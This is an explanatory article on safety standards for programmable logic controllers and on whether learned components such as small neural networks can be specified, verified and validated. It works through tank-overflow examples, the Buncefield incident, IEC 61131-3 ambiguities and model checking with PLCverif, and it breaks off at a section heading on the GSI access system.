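# Standards for validating learned components in safety-critical industrial control

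## Programmable controllers, safety functions and learned components

Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) are the industrial computers that run machines, trains and process plants. A PLC reads sensors, runs a control program and sets actuators such as valves and motors, repeating this cycle while the plant is running. Engineers write these programs in languages defined by IEC 61131-3, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The IEC publishes standards for electrical equipment, including the equipment that protects people when control goes wrong.

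Learned components are a newer kind of control system component, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data or from trial and error rather than being written down by an engineer. Whether anyone can write standards for them comparable to those for controllers depends on two easily confused questions: whether a standard can specify exactly what the component computes, and whether anyone can show that this computation is what the plant needs.

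### One scan of a tank controller

A storage tank ten metres high might have one inlet valve and a level gauge. The controller's program closes the valve when the level reaches 9.0 metres, opens it again when the level falls below 8.5 metres, and leaves it as it was in between. *Combinatorial Modeling and Test Case Generation for Industrial Control Software using ACTS* (Ericsson and Enoiu, 2018) describes how a controller runs such a program in a loop, reading the inputs, executing the program and writing the outputs. Each pass is called a scan cycle.

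Suppose a scan takes a tenth of a second and the level has just reached 9.01 metres. The controller copies the gauge reading into its memory, and the program works from that copy so that the number cannot change halfway through. The program compares 9.01 with 9.0, switches a stored bit called "filling" from true to false, and sets the valve command to "closed". The controller sends the command to the valve only after these steps. If the tank fills at a millimetre per second, the level rises by only a tenth of a millimetre during the scan, less than it rises during the seconds the valve takes to shut.

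At 8.7 metres, the right command is "open" if the tank has been filling and "closed" if it has been draining, so the output depends on the stored bit as well as the gauge reading. A program's execution semantics are the rules that determine its result from its inputs and stored state.

### The same tank with a separate shutdown

The functions described so far are ordinary control. The first edition of the process-industry safety standard IEC 61511-1 (IEC, 2003) defined a safety function as one intended to achieve or maintain a safe state of the process with respect to a specific hazardous event. For the tank, the event is an overflow and the safe state is a closed inlet. A safety function for it might consist of a second level sensor that trips at 9.6 metres, its own logic, and a second valve in the inlet pipe. If nothing goes wrong, this function can go a decade without acting.

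The second sensor is needed because the control program depends on its gauge. If the gauge sticks at 8.8 metres while the tank is filling, the program receives 8.8 in every scan and keeps the valve open, as programmed. A similar failure happened at the Buncefield oil depot north of London on 11 December 2005. According to the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the British major-hazard regulators' account of the causes, the gauge on a petrol tank stopped registering the rising level at 03:05. The gauge's three alarms used the same stuck reading, so they did not sound. An independent high-level switch above them should have closed the pipeline valves, but it was inoperable. Petrol began to spill at 05:37, and more than 250,000 litres had escaped by the time the vapour exploded and injured over 40 people.

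The Buncefield gauge informed people in a control room, not an automatic program, but either fails if the reading sticks. In its draft standard *Safety Integrity for Overfill Prevention Systems for Bulk Fuel Storage Tanks* (2008), the COMAH Competent Authority asked for automatic overfill prevention "physically and electrically separate and independent from the tank gauging system".

### How reliable a safety function has to be

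IEC 61508 is the general standard for such equipment, including emergency shutdowns, railway signalling and crane load indicators. IEC (2017) describes IEC 61511 as the process-sector implementation of IEC 61508. Both standards separate what a safety function does from how dependably it does it. In an example from IEC (2022), a valve must open within 2 seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar, and the function must cut the risk by a factor of 150. Engineers get the required action from a hazard analysis and the risk reduction factor from a risk assessment.

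The factor places the function in one of four safety integrity levels (SILs). In the table, the figures for functions that act rarely come from *SIL Calculations* (2024), a workshop by the 61508 Association, a cross-industry safety group. The hourly figures for functions in frequent or continuous use come from a poster by the instrument maker PR electronics.

| SIL | Average probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour |
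|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

A "demand" is an occasion on which the function has to act, and the risk reduction factor is one divided by the probability that it then fails. If ordinary control lets the tank rise to 9.6 metres once in ten years, a SIL 1 shutdown function with a risk reduction factor of 80 reduces overflows to about one every 800 years.

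The failure rates in the Association's workshop show where such a number comes from. A pressure transmitter, which measures the level in a tank from the pressure at the bottom, has about 5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour that its own diagnostics miss, and a valve assembly has 2.1 × 10⁻⁶. With a test every 8,760 hours, once a year, such a failure stays hidden for half a year on average. The probability that the part won't work when needed is therefore roughly the failure rate times 4,380 hours, which is 0.0022 for the transmitter and 0.0092 for the valve. Adding the electronics and the repair times brings the sum to about 0.012, a risk reduction factor of about 85. With three transmitters, any two of which suffice, and two valves instead of one, the Association calculates a factor of 777, which is SIL 2. More cautious assumptions about shared causes of failure and about faults that the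 yearly test misses reduce it to 295.

### Faults that have no failure rate

These calculations do not account for mistakes in the program. In IEC usage, a fault is an abnormal condition that may stop a unit from performing its function, and a failure is the loss of that function. Random hardware faults come from wear and degradation, such as when a seal hardens or a transistor fails. Nobody can predict when a particular part will fail, but large numbers of parts fail at predictable rates. Systematic faults, which include software errors, follow deterministically from a cause such as a wrong specification, a design error or a bad maintenance procedure, and only a change to the design or the procedure removes them. If a program compares a level in centimetres with a limit in metres, every controller running it makes the same error under the same conditions, and a second controller with the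 same program adds no protection against it.

The Buncefield switch had a systematic fault, a kind that tables of component failure rates do not cover. Its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position, but the supplier had not explained this to the company that installed it. The installers apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering and left it off.

IEC states that engineers can quantify random failures statistically, but not systematic ones. For software, its standards prescribe practices such as design methods, reviews and tests, with stricter demands at higher SILs. A learned component's errors are also systematic, since the same frozen network makes the same mistake in every plant that uses it. But the prescribed practices depend on a design that someone wrote and others can review. Sovrano and Masetti (2022) point out in *Foreseeing the Impact of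 the Proposed AI Act* that the software tables of IEC 61508 do not recommend AI at SIL 2 or above. They discuss the 2010 edition, which is still current. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page lists early 2027 as the expected date for the next edition, whose draft adds definitions for artificial intelligence.

### A network with nine numbers

A neural network small enough to write out in full can take over the tank's ordinary control. It has two inputs: the level *x*, as a fraction of the tank's height, and the outflow *y*, as a fraction of its maximum. It computes two intermediate values and from them the valve opening:

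- *a* = max(0, −5*x* + 0.5*y* + 4.2)
- *b* = max(0, −2*x* + *y* + 1.5)
- opening = 0.6*a* + 0.4*b* + 0.1, cut off at 0 and 1

The network has nine parameters, made up of weights, which are the multipliers, and biases, which are the constants added at the end of each line. The operation max(0, …) is the activation function. It lets the network respond differently in different regions of its input; without it, the network would reduce to a single weighted sum. Larger networks repeat this pattern with thousands or billions of parameters.

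Training sets the network's nine parameters. Typically, a program starts with random values, compares the network's output with valve settings chosen by skilled operators, and slightly adjusts each parameter to reduce the error. It repeats the comparison and adjustment many thousands of times. At a level of 0.8 and an outflow of 0.6, both *a* and *b* are 0.5 and the valve opening is 0.6. If the inlet and outlet have the same capacity, this opening is sensible because it holds the level steady.

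When the tank is full and the outflow is zero, *a* and *b* are both 0 and the opening is 0.1, so the valve never fully closes. If the operators' records all come from weekdays, when fuel is always leaving the tank, they contain no example of a nearly full tank with no outflow, so training could not correct this error. On the first weekend with no outflow, the tank fills at a tenth of its normal speed, rising from nine metres to the brim in just under three hours.

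The separate shutdown would normally stop it. But the factor of 85 depends on rare demands and a yearly test. If the network pushes the tank to the trip level every weekend, the tank will overflow on the first weekend after a hidden failure, so overflows will happen about as often as the shutdown equipment fails. For the single transmitter and valve above, that is about 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, or once in about 44 years, compared with once in about 850 years when there was one demand in ten years. A poor learned controller can therefore undo much of the protection that a safety function gives, even though nobody classes the controller as safety equipment.

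### Frozen models and models that go on learning

Once training ends, an engineer can copy the nine numbers into the controller as constants and program it to run the three formulas in every scan, between reading the inputs and writing the outputs. The network is then a frozen model, meaning that its parameters no longer change. Some frozen models also store values from one scan to the next, as the hand-written program does with its "filling" bit, but their parameters stay fixed.

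A component that keeps learning in use adjusts its parameters, say every hour, using the plant's latest data. The parameters become part of its stored state. A standard could still specify the update rule exactly, so the computation can be well defined. However, evidence from tests on Monday's parameters does not automatically apply to Tuesday's. Retraining a frozen model offline and installing the new version is less of a problem, because someone can test the replacement before it controls the valve.

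### In what sense learned components lack fixed semantics

The execution of a frozen network can be defined exactly, so a standard like IEC 61131-3 can apply to it, although people sometimes object that learned components have no fixed semantics. The three formulas give one output for each pair of inputs, provided that the definition also specifies the number format, order of operations and rounding. Computers round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the last digit. In the usual 64-bit format, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 from left to right and 0.6 if the machine adds 0.2 and 0.3 first. Ordinary control programs that use decimal fractions need the same care.

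The objection probably owes much of its appeal to large language models, the networks behind chatbots, which can answer the same question differently on two runs. Most of this variation is by design. The network computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, and the surrounding software uses those probabilities to draw one at random. Some variation can remain even if the software always takes the most probable fragment, because servers process many users' requests together and the grouping can change the order in which numbers are added. This can alter the last digit of a result, which occasionally changes which of two almost equally probable fragments is chosen, and the texts diverge from there. A provider may also replace the model without changing its name. None of these causes comes from training, and the nine-number network returns the same bits every time when it runs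 on one processor with a fixed order of operations.

The objection is right, however, that the nine numbers don't specify the intended function, meaning what the component is supposed to do in the plant. At a level of 0.95 and an outflow of 0.6, the network opens the valve by 18 per cent. That may be good control if the aim is to slow the fall in level while fuel is leaving, but it is a violation if the site has a rule that the inlet stays shut above nine metres.

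Hand-written programs do not contain their purpose either, and a programmer can flawlessly implement the wrong rule, but a reader can compare the line that closes the valve at 9.0 metres with the requirement it is meant to meet. IEC describes the restricted languages typical of controllers as offering "a close functional correspondence with the functions required to achieve the application". The bias of 0.1 corresponds to no requirement and is just the value it had when training stopped.

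### Verification and validation

Verification checks a component against its written specification. For the small network, this check can be complete. If each of its two inputs can take 4,096 values, there are about 16.8 million combinations, and a computer that needs a microsecond for each can test them all in 17 seconds. Given the rule "above 0.95 the opening must be 0", the check fails at once. Ten such inputs would make more than 10³⁶ combinations, too many to test. Ordinary control software has the same problem. The train-control engineers whom Ericsson and Enoiu consulted classed programs with roughly 10 to 23 inputs as large, and Ericsson and Enoiu see no practical way to test every combination in industrial software. Larger networks therefore need mathematical proof or tests on a sample. In every case, someone must first supply the rule, which the training data do not contain.

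Validation, in the broad engineering sense, means checking that the result meets the real need, for example that a particular tank with a slow valve and a gauge that can misread foam does not overflow. IEC uses the word more narrowly, for showing that the installed safety function meets its safety requirements specification in all respects. A component can pass validation in this narrow sense and still be wrong if the specification is wrong. The British safety regulator studied 34 control-system incidents and, according to IEC's summary, traced 44 per cent primarily to the specification and 15 per cent to design and implementation. The sample is small and covers only systems that failed, but it shows that specifications can be at fault even when people write them deliberately.

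## IEC 61131-3: the standard for controller programming languages

Until the 1990s, a controller program usually ran only on one manufacturer's equipment. Manufacturers had their own languages, or their own dialects of the circuit-like diagrams that electricians could already read, so a factory that changed supplier had to rewrite its programs and retrain the people who maintained them. IEC's *Programmable controllers* (1993), the first edition of what is now IEC 61131-3, introduced a common set of languages. According to PLCopen, an association of manufacturers and users that promotes the standard, the standard's main objective was to standardise existing languages.

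The manufacturers who agreed on IEC 61131-3 had products in factories from the start, and later revisions have avoided making those products non-compliant. IEC's *Programmable controllers* (2013), the third edition, added object-oriented programming as a compatible extension of the second. The fourth edition, IEC's *Programmable controllers* (2025), replaced the third on 22 May 2025. CENELEC, the European electrical standards body, adopted the new text unchanged, and its members have until 31 July 2028 to withdraw conflicting national standards.

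The fourth edition specifies the syntax and execution semantics of three languages: structured text, ladder diagram and function block diagram. It also includes sequential function chart, a set of elements for organising a program into steps. It removes instruction list, a language resembling assembly code that the IEC had deprecated in 2013.

### The notations

A ladder diagram looks like the wiring plan of a relay cabinet. Power flows from a rail on the left, through contacts that stand for conditions, to coils on the right that stand for outputs. A function block diagram connects boxes such as adders, comparators and timers with lines that carry values. Structured text resembles the programming language Pascal, with assignments, IF statements and loops, and suits calculations that would be awkward to draw.

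Programmers use a sequential function chart when a process goes through stages, such as filling a tank, heating it and draining it. Each step has actions, and the next step begins when a condition called a transition becomes true. Each call evaluates the chart at most once, so the controller has to call it repeatedly for the process to advance.

According to PLCopen, tools cannot translate every one of these notations into every other, although many people assume they can. Function block diagrams, for example, cannot represent expressions that involve array variables.

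### An on-delay timer, scan by scan

Suppose the tank from the previous section has a float switch near the top, and waves make it flicker. An engineer wants a horn to sound only when the switch has been on for half a second without a break. The standard has a ready-made function block for this, the on-delay timer TON. In structured text the program is:

```
PROGRAM HighLevel
VAR
    Float AT %IX0.3 : BOOL;
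    Horn  AT %QX0.1 : BOOL;
    Delay : TON;
END_VAR
Delay(IN := Float, PT := T#500ms);
Horn := Delay.Q;
END_PROGRAM
```

The codes after AT are the addresses of the switch's input and the horn's output. TON has an input IN for the condition and an input PT for the preset time. Its outputs are Q, which the program passes on to the horn, and the elapsed time ET. In ladder form the same logic is a single rung:

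```
|                  Delay                |
|               +---------+             |
|    Float      |   TON   |     Horn    |
|-----| |-------|IN      Q|------( )----|
|    T#500ms ---|PT     ET|             |
|               +---------+             |
```

If each scan takes 20 ms, the elapsed time is 0 in the scan where the controller first reads the switch as on, and it rises by 20 ms with each scan after that. After 24 scans it is 480 ms and the horn is still silent. After 25 scans it reaches 500 ms, Q becomes true, and the controller switches the horn on at the end of that scan. If the switch reads off in any scan before that, the elapsed time resets to zero and the wait starts again.

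The real delay is slightly longer than the preset. The float may rise just after the controller has read its inputs, which adds up to 20 ms. On a slower controller with a 30 ms scan, the timer takes 17 scans, or 510 ms, to pass 500 ms. Both controllers execute the program correctly, and the difference hardly matters for a horn.

The standard defines TON, an off-delay timer and a pulse timer with timing diagrams, and the fourth edition also contains a recommended implementation in pseudocode. The standard counters count up, down or in both directions, and they add or subtract one only when their input changes from off to on. Without that rule, a switch that stayed on for three seconds would be counted 150 times at 20 ms per scan.

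### Numbers and conversions

Every variable has a data type that fixes its size and range. An INT is a 16-bit signed integer, from −32,768 to 32,767. Integers can also have 8, 32 or 64 bits, and every size comes in signed and unsigned versions. REAL and LREAL are 32-bit and 64-bit floating-point numbers in the formats defined by ISO/IEC 60559. The manufacturer chooses the size of the TIME type, while LTIME always has 64 bits and counts in nanoseconds. The fourth edition added UTF-8 strings, which can hold text in any script.

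These types prevent a program from silently mixing incompatible values, such as a duration and a level. In an early edition, according to PLCopen, a programmer had to convert an INT explicitly before storing it in a REAL variable. Since 2013, the standard has allowed the compiler to convert a value implicitly when the target type can hold every value of the source type, as when an INT becomes a REAL. The programmer must write other conversions explicitly, such as REAL to INT, which discards the fraction.

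The neural network with nine numbers from the previous section needs nothing beyond this. In structured text it takes three statements:

```
a := MAX(0.0, -5.0*x + 0.5*y + 4.2);
b := MAX(0.0, -2.0*x + y + 1.5);
opening := LIMIT(0.0, 0.6*a + 0.4*b + 0.1, 1.0);
```

The last digit of the opening may vary between controllers if one compiler keeps intermediate results at a higher precision than another.

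### Units that remember and units that don't

The standard divides code into units. A function, such as MAX above, computes its result from its inputs alone. A function block also has memory, and a programmer has to create a named copy of it, called an instance, before using it. "Delay" in the alarm program is an instance of TON, and it keeps its elapsed time from one scan to the next. A program is the largest unit and combines the others. The third edition added classes, which bundle data with the operations on it, as in most modern programming languages.

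If a second float switch is added, it needs its own timer instance, because an instance stores its elapsed time between calls. If the programmer instead calls "Delay" once for each switch, both calls change the same stored time. While the first switch is on and the second is off, the first call starts the timer and the second resets it on every scan, so the horn never sounds.

The standard also distinguishes memory that survives a power cut from memory that does not. If power fails while the tank is draining and the level is 8.7 metres, a "filling" bit declared as retentive is still false after a warm restart, so the valve stays closed. An ordinary bit returns to its initial value, and if that value is true, the controller starts filling the tank.

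### Tasks and the order of evaluation

A controller often runs several programs at different speeds. Engineers group them into tasks, each of which runs either at a fixed interval or when an event triggers it. Each task also has a priority, with 0 as the highest. A program without a task runs continuously at the lowest priority.

The standard permits two ways of handling conflicts between tasks. Suppose a fast task is due every 10 ms, and a slow one has just begun a calculation that takes 30 ms. Under preemptive scheduling, the controller interrupts the calculation, runs the fast task and then resumes the calculation. Under non-preemptive scheduling, it finishes the calculation first, so the fast task starts late and may miss runs. Both methods are optional features in the standard's table on tasks, so the same project can behave differently on two compliant controllers.

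If a fast task interrupts a slow one that has updated the tank's level but not yet its outflow, the fast task works with two values that never occurred together. The fourth edition of IEC 61131-3 addresses this with mutexes, which are locks that only one task can hold at a time, and semaphores, which limit how many tasks can use a resource at once. It includes reference implementations of both.

The controller evaluates the rungs of a ladder program from top to bottom. If one rung switches on a bit called "High" and the rung below it uses "High" to close a valve, the valve command changes in the same scan. If an engineer swaps the rungs, the command changes one scan later. In a function block diagram, the controller evaluates a box only after it has the values of all the box's inputs. Where the lines form a loop, it uses the value from the previous evaluation. If a diagram has several separate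 networks, the standard lets the manufacturer decide how to determine their order.

IEC's *Industrial-process measurement and control* (2017), a technical report with guidelines for using the languages, lists expecting the programs in a task to run one after another as a deprecated practice. Programmers can easily come to rely on this order, even though it isn't guaranteed.

### What a claim of conformity covers

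A manufacturer can comply with IEC 61131-3 without supporting all of it. The standard lists its features in numbered tables (75 in the fourth edition), from the character set to the coils of ladder diagrams. The manufacturer provides a subset of these features and declares which ones in an implementer's compliance statement. logi.cals' *IEC-compliance* is such a statement for the programming tool logi.CAD 3, with a tick or a cross for each numbered feature.

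The subsets can differ considerably. In *K-ST*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) found 10 basic data types in GX Works2, a Mitsubishi programming tool, and 17 in CODESYS, which many controller manufacturers use. Even two Siemens product lines, the S7-1200 and the S7-1500, differed in the type conversions they accepted. Knowing only that a product "complies with IEC 61131-3" is therefore very little help in predicting whether a given program will run on it.

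The second edition of IEC's *Programmable controllers* (2003) covered the compliance of programs as well as systems. A compliant program had to give the same results on every compliant system that supported its features, except for differences caused by timing, implementation-dependent features and error handling, which include most of the differences that matter in practice.

The IEC leaves it to independent bodies to certify that products conform. Manufacturers also have some influence on what conformity means. Holobloc's *Log of errata in IEC 61131-3 (2003)* (2007) records how the responsible IEC working group handled proposed corrections to the second edition. One correction concerned EN and ENO, the signals that switch a block on and report that it has run. A footnote required manufacturers who supported these signals in one language to support them in all. PLCopen objected that this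 would make existing compliant products non-compliant, and the working group changed the rule to let manufacturers claim the feature for a single language.

### Why whole programs seldom move

PLCopen answers "Possibly no" to the question of whether IEC 61131-3 software can move from one manufacturer's controller to another's. For example, the address %IX0.3 in the alarm program means nothing on a controller with a different numbering scheme. The new controller may also not offer the same scan rate, may lack a feature that the program uses, or may set a lower limit on text length or array size. PLCopen is more optimistic about single functions and function blocks in structured text, since engineers can copy them as plain text and they need not contain any addresses.

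PLCopen also named the lack of a standard file format, but that reason is out of date because the IEC published one in 2019 as IEC 61131-10. PLCopen developed the format, which is based on XML, a common notation for structured data. A file contains a project's text, the layout of its diagrams and any extra data a manufacturer attaches, so an engineer can export a whole project from one programming tool and import it into another. The ONNX format serves roughly the same purpose for neural networks.

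The format only lets the importing tool read the file. The tool still cannot run features it does not support, and someone still has to assign the new addresses and check the timing.

### A restricted language for safety functions

IEC notes that neither IEC 61131-3 nor the guidelines explicitly address the safety of controllers or their software, and refers readers to IEC 61508. *On analysing the semantics of IEC61131-3 ST and IL applications* (de Sousa, 2013) reports that IEC 61508 recognises the IEC 61131-3 languages as appropriate for safety-related applications and suggests static analysis, which means searching a program for errors without running it.

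PLCopen's safety specification, first published in 2006, restricts programmers to ladder or function block diagrams for safety functions. They build these functions from a library of ready-made blocks for common tasks, such as emergency stops, guard doors and two-hand controls. At the basic level, they may only connect the blocks with simple logic. The extended level lets them write their own blocks using more of the language, but these blocks need more thorough checking.

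The specification also adds a data type, SAFEBOOL, for on/off signals from safety equipment, so that a programming tool can prevent an ordinary signal from being used in place of a safe one. The two types can be combined with AND. If "LevelSafe" is a SAFEBOOL and "OpenRequest" comes from ordinary control, "LevelSafe AND OpenRequest" still counts as safe, because the ordinary signal can keep the valve closed but cannot open it against the safety function. The tool rejects an OR of the two, because "OpenRequest" could then open the valve even when "LevelSafe" is false. The rule would work just as well if a neural network produced the request, since it does not depend on where the ordinary signal comes from.

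### Legal programs with more than one result

Mário de Sousa of the University of Porto found many of the standard's gaps while writing a compiler for it, which requires deciding what every construct does. *Proposed corrections to the IEC 61131-3 standard* (de Sousa, 2010) lists deficiencies in the second edition and suggests new wording. *Ambiguities in IEC 61131-3 ST and IL expression semantics* (de Sousa, 2015) covers expressions, such as the right-hand side of an assignment. It gives examples of legal code that may produce different results on different systems, and compares several commercial compilers. De Sousa also wrote a tool that finds such code and applied it to programs used in real plants.

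A typical trap is how much of a condition the controller evaluates:

```
IF n <> 0 AND total / n > 10 THEN
```

A programmer may put a test for zero before a division by *n* in the same AND expression to prevent a division by zero. If the compiled code skips the division when the test fails, the controller never divides by zero. If it evaluates both halves, the controller divides by zero when *n* is 0 and may halt or continue with a meaningless number. The third edition of the standard permits compilers to skip the second half but does not require it, so both behaviours are compliant. CODESYS has a separate operator, AND_THEN, that guarantees the skip, but a program that uses it works only with tools that have the same extension.

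The standard officially permits a similar ambiguity in sequential function charts. When a step ends, some controllers run its actions one last time for cleanup, and others do not. If an action adds 1 to a counter in every scan and its step lasts 50 scans, the counter ends at 51 on a controller that does the final run and at 50 on one that does not. The log on Holobloc shows that the working group saw that readers could take the table of options to allow both behaviours in the same system. The group kept both options but added a footnote making them mutually exclusive.

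A more serious case in the log involves a step that "sets" an on/off output so that it stays on after the step has ended. The standard implemented this with a latch that writes "on" again in every scan. If a step sets a horn this way and a separate program for the operator's acknowledge button writes "off", the horn is on again one scan later. The working group called this use unintended. In 2007 it agreed to make it an error for any other part of a program to change such an output, but it left the latch unchanged.

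The comment log also included de Sousa's observations from an earlier compiler project, but the working group referred them back to PLCopen because they were not written as specific changes in the appropriate format.

### Errors in the standard's own examples

The 2003 edition had an annex of example function blocks, including alarms, averages and a PID controller, the most common kind of automatic controller in industry. The annex was "informative", so nobody had to follow it, but manufacturers still based their libraries on it. In *Formal verification of function blocks applied to IEC 61131-3* (2015), Pang, Wang and colleagues at McMaster University in Canada checked every block in the annex.

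For each block, they wrote a table of input conditions and required outputs, in which exactly one row must apply to each possible input. They then used PVS, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to try to prove that the standard's code did what the table required. Where the annex gave a block in both structured text and a diagram, they also tried to prove that the two versions were equivalent. They found ambiguous descriptions, missing assumptions about inputs and pairs of implementations that did not match. For a block that manages a stack of numbers, for example, the diagram fixed an order of execution that the text version did not require.

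LIMITS_ALARM is among the blocks for which Pang and colleagues report possible missing assumptions. It raises a high alarm when a value exceeds an upper limit *H* and a low alarm when it drops below a lower limit *L*. To prevent flickering, it keeps each alarm on until the value has moved back by a margin EPS. From the formulas in the annex, the thresholds are:

| Alarm | Switches on | Switches off |
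|---|---|---|
| High | above *H* | below *H* − EPS |
| Low | below *L* | above *L* + EPS |

With limits of 9.0 and 8.5 metres and a margin of 0.1, the block works well on the tank. With a margin of 0.8, the high alarm comes on at 9.1 metres and stays on until the level is below 8.2. At 8.4 metres the low alarm comes on too, so the operator sees both alarms at once. The code does what its author wrote, but nothing states that the margin must be smaller than the gap between the limits.

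Pang and colleagues had to write the requirements themselves, based on their experience and what they took to be each block's purpose, and they concede that readers may not agree with their versions. Some of their "errors" are therefore disagreements about intent. Their main complaint about the examples is that the annex described behaviour by giving code, which shows what a block computes but not what it is for. Companies in safety-critical industries had to work out the purpose themselves, at considerable cost. The 2013 edition dropped the annex and its faulty examples but did not provide correct replacements. Pang and colleagues still thought some of the blocks in the main text could be improved.

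### K-ST, an executable definition of structured text

A reference semantics is a definition of a language that is precise enough to compare compilers against. IEC 61131-3 has none for structured text, so Wang and colleagues wrote one, called K-ST. They used the K framework, which generates an interpreter from a written set of rules for a programming language. K-ST has 876 rules. The rule for assignment, for example, looks up where a variable is stored and replaces the value there.

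Wang and colleagues tested K-ST on programs from GitHub. They collected 4,853 programs and kept 567 after discarding those that were incomplete or in other languages. K-ST could run 509 of these, totalling 26,137 lines of code. The rest needed functions specific to a manufacturer or to particular hardware. The researchers had to compare the results with those of CODESYS, GX Works2 and CX-Programmer by hand because these tools are closed products. They found that K-ST gave the same outputs.

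The comparison of K-ST with manufacturers' compilers is partly circular, because Wang and colleagues took rules from manufacturers' manuals where the official documents gave none. K-ST is therefore better evidence of what compilers do than of what the standard requires. The tests used programs without external input and compared the final values of all variables, so they do not cover scan timing or task scheduling.

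The standard treats integer overflow as an error, but manufacturers decide how their systems handle it. Wang and colleagues found that compilers generally cut off the excess bits without warning. If a program adds up the litres delivered in an INT and the total passes 32,767, it jumps to −32,768, and a check for "more than 30,000 litres" then fails to trigger.

Their other prominent example is the remainder of a negative division. K-ST and CODESYS give −1 for −7 MOD 3, whereas OpenPLC, an open-source controller platform, gave 2. Mathematicians accept both, but a program that uses the result to pick an entry from a list will pick a different one, or one that doesn't exist. The 2003 edition of the standard defines the result. Integer division drops the fraction, so −7 / 3 is −2, and the remainder is −7 − (−2 × 3) = −1. OpenPLC was therefore wrong, and Beremiz, a project that uses the same compiler,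 has since corrected the result. Wang and colleagues consider the behaviour undefined, but their source for the official language was a 2010 textbook.

To search OpenPLC for further errors, Wang and colleagues made 33,330 variants of 30 of the programs by changing them at random, for example by replacing a plus with a minus or deleting a statement. Not counting variants that ran too long, both systems completed 10,186, and their results differed in 735 cases, about 7 per cent. Both systems also completed 479 of the unaltered programs from GitHub, and their results always matched. Most programmers seem to stay within the part of the language that everyone interprets in the same way, with the differences arising in less common uses.

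Wang and colleagues report five bugs and nine functional defects in OpenPLC. The compiler crashed if a program's first statement began with the letters "VAR", even when they were only the start of a variable's name. It caught explicit divisions by zero and explicit accesses beyond the end of an array, but allowed implicit ones. It also accepted a modulo operation with no divisor. The fifth bug is doubtful. OpenPLC returned 0 for the remainder after division by zero, which is what the 2003 edition of the standard prescribes. The functional defects are mostly missing features, such as the power operator and arithmetic on bytes. Some of these omissions may be legitimate, because the standard lets manufacturers leave out many features.

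These disputes are mildly encouraging for learned components, because they arise from integer overflow, remainders, partly evaluated conditions and stored state, none of which appear in the three statements of the nine-number network. Apart from the rounding, the network's computation is easier to standardise than that of many hand-written programs.

### Repairs in later editions

PLCopen lists contradictions found in practice among the reasons for revising the standard, and the fixes have come slowly. In the first edition, it could be unclear whether a number such as 73 was an 8-bit or a 32-bit value. GlobalSpec's *Programming Industrial Control Systems Using IEC 1131-3, Revised Edition* describes the proposed remedy, a prefix that states the type, as in SINT#73, and the second edition adopted it. The third edition, 20 years after the first, added rules for implicit and explicit type conversion,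 according to PLCopen's *Enhanced IEC 61131-3*.

The IEC solved some problems by removing the features that caused them. In 2025 it removed instruction list, a language in which a program works on a single unnamed register. A compiler cannot always tell what type of value the register holds, so errors may appear only while the plant is running. Existing plants will keep their old instruction list programs for years.

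Revisions have also introduced new contradictions. The third edition contains a formal grammar, a set of rules that define which programs are legal. While building a parser from this grammar, de Sousa and Silva found many places where it disagreed with the main text (*Internal Inconsistencies in the third edition of the IEC 61131-3 International Standard*, 2016). A compiler built from the grammar could therefore reject a program that follows the text. The fourth edition still includes the grammar, in an annex that is as binding as the main text.

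## Checking controller programs: a CERN and GSI safety system and the K-ESBMC tests

Where IEC 61131-3 fully defines the result of a scan, a computer can check everything a program might do instead of trying a few cases. In model checking, a tool automatically searches the program's states for one that breaks a stated rule, and either finds one or proves that none exists.

### A door interlock, checked by hand

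Suppose a hall with a particle beam has one door. Before the beam starts, someone searches the hall and turns a key switch to confirm that it is empty. The program stores this in a bit called "Searched" and clears the bit when the door opens:

```
BeamOn := Searched;
IF SearchKey THEN Searched := TRUE; END_IF;
IF NOT DoorClosed THEN Searched := FALSE; END_IF;
```

To check this program, an engineer or a tool first turns one scan into a transition system, which lists the output and new stored value for every combination of inputs and old stored value. One stored bit and two inputs make eight combinations, which fit into five rows because the key often makes no difference.

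| Searched before | Door | Key | Beam | Searched after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | open | either | off | no |
| no | closed | not turned | off | no |
| no | closed | turned | off | yes |
| yes | open | either | on | no |
| yes | closed | either | on | yes |

The next step is to state the property, for example that the beam is never on in a scan that reads the door as open. The search begins with "Searched" at its initial value, no, so only the first three rows apply to the first scan, and the beam is off in all of them. The third row changes "Searched" to yes, so the last two rows can apply to the second scan, and the fourth row violates the property.

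The counterexample is the path to that row. In scan 1, the door is closed and someone turns the key. In scan 2, the door is open and the beam is on. By scan 3 the beam is off again, so a tester who opens the door and looks at the beam lamp a second later would notice nothing wrong.

The counterexample also shows the cause. The first line sets the beam from the value that "Searched" had at the end of the previous scan. If the engineer moves this line to the end, the beam follows the new value, which is "no" in every row with an open door. The rows cover both stored values and all inputs, so the rule then holds for any number of scans.

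Real programs need a computer for this because each additional stored bit doubles the number of states. Some tools represent large sets of states as single formulas. Others use bounded model checking, which limits the search to a fixed number of scans. The search must cover at least two scans to find the error in the faulty interlock.

### PLCverif

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, built PLCverif, a tool that does this for industrial programs. Lopez-Miguel, Tournier and Fernandez (2022), in *PLCverif*, date its first release within CERN to 2019. *Working Together for Safer Systems*, by Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, describes how the tool works and reports that CERN made it open source in September 2020.

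An engineer gives PLCverif the controller code and a requirement. The requirement can be an assertion in the code, a template filled in with variables and conditions, or a sentence in the restricted English of FRET, a NASA tool for writing requirements. PLCverif translates the code and the requirement into graphs whose arrows are labeled with the program's conditions and assignments, then simplifies the graphs and passes them to a separate model checker. The engineer gets a report with the verdict and, if the program breaks the requirement, the input values that cause this.

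The meaning of a positive verdict depends on the model checker. According to *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026), a paper on a rival tool, PLCverif can use nuXmv, which can prove that a property holds for any number of scans, or CBMC, which is bounded and cannot. Theta is a third option.

### The access system at GSI

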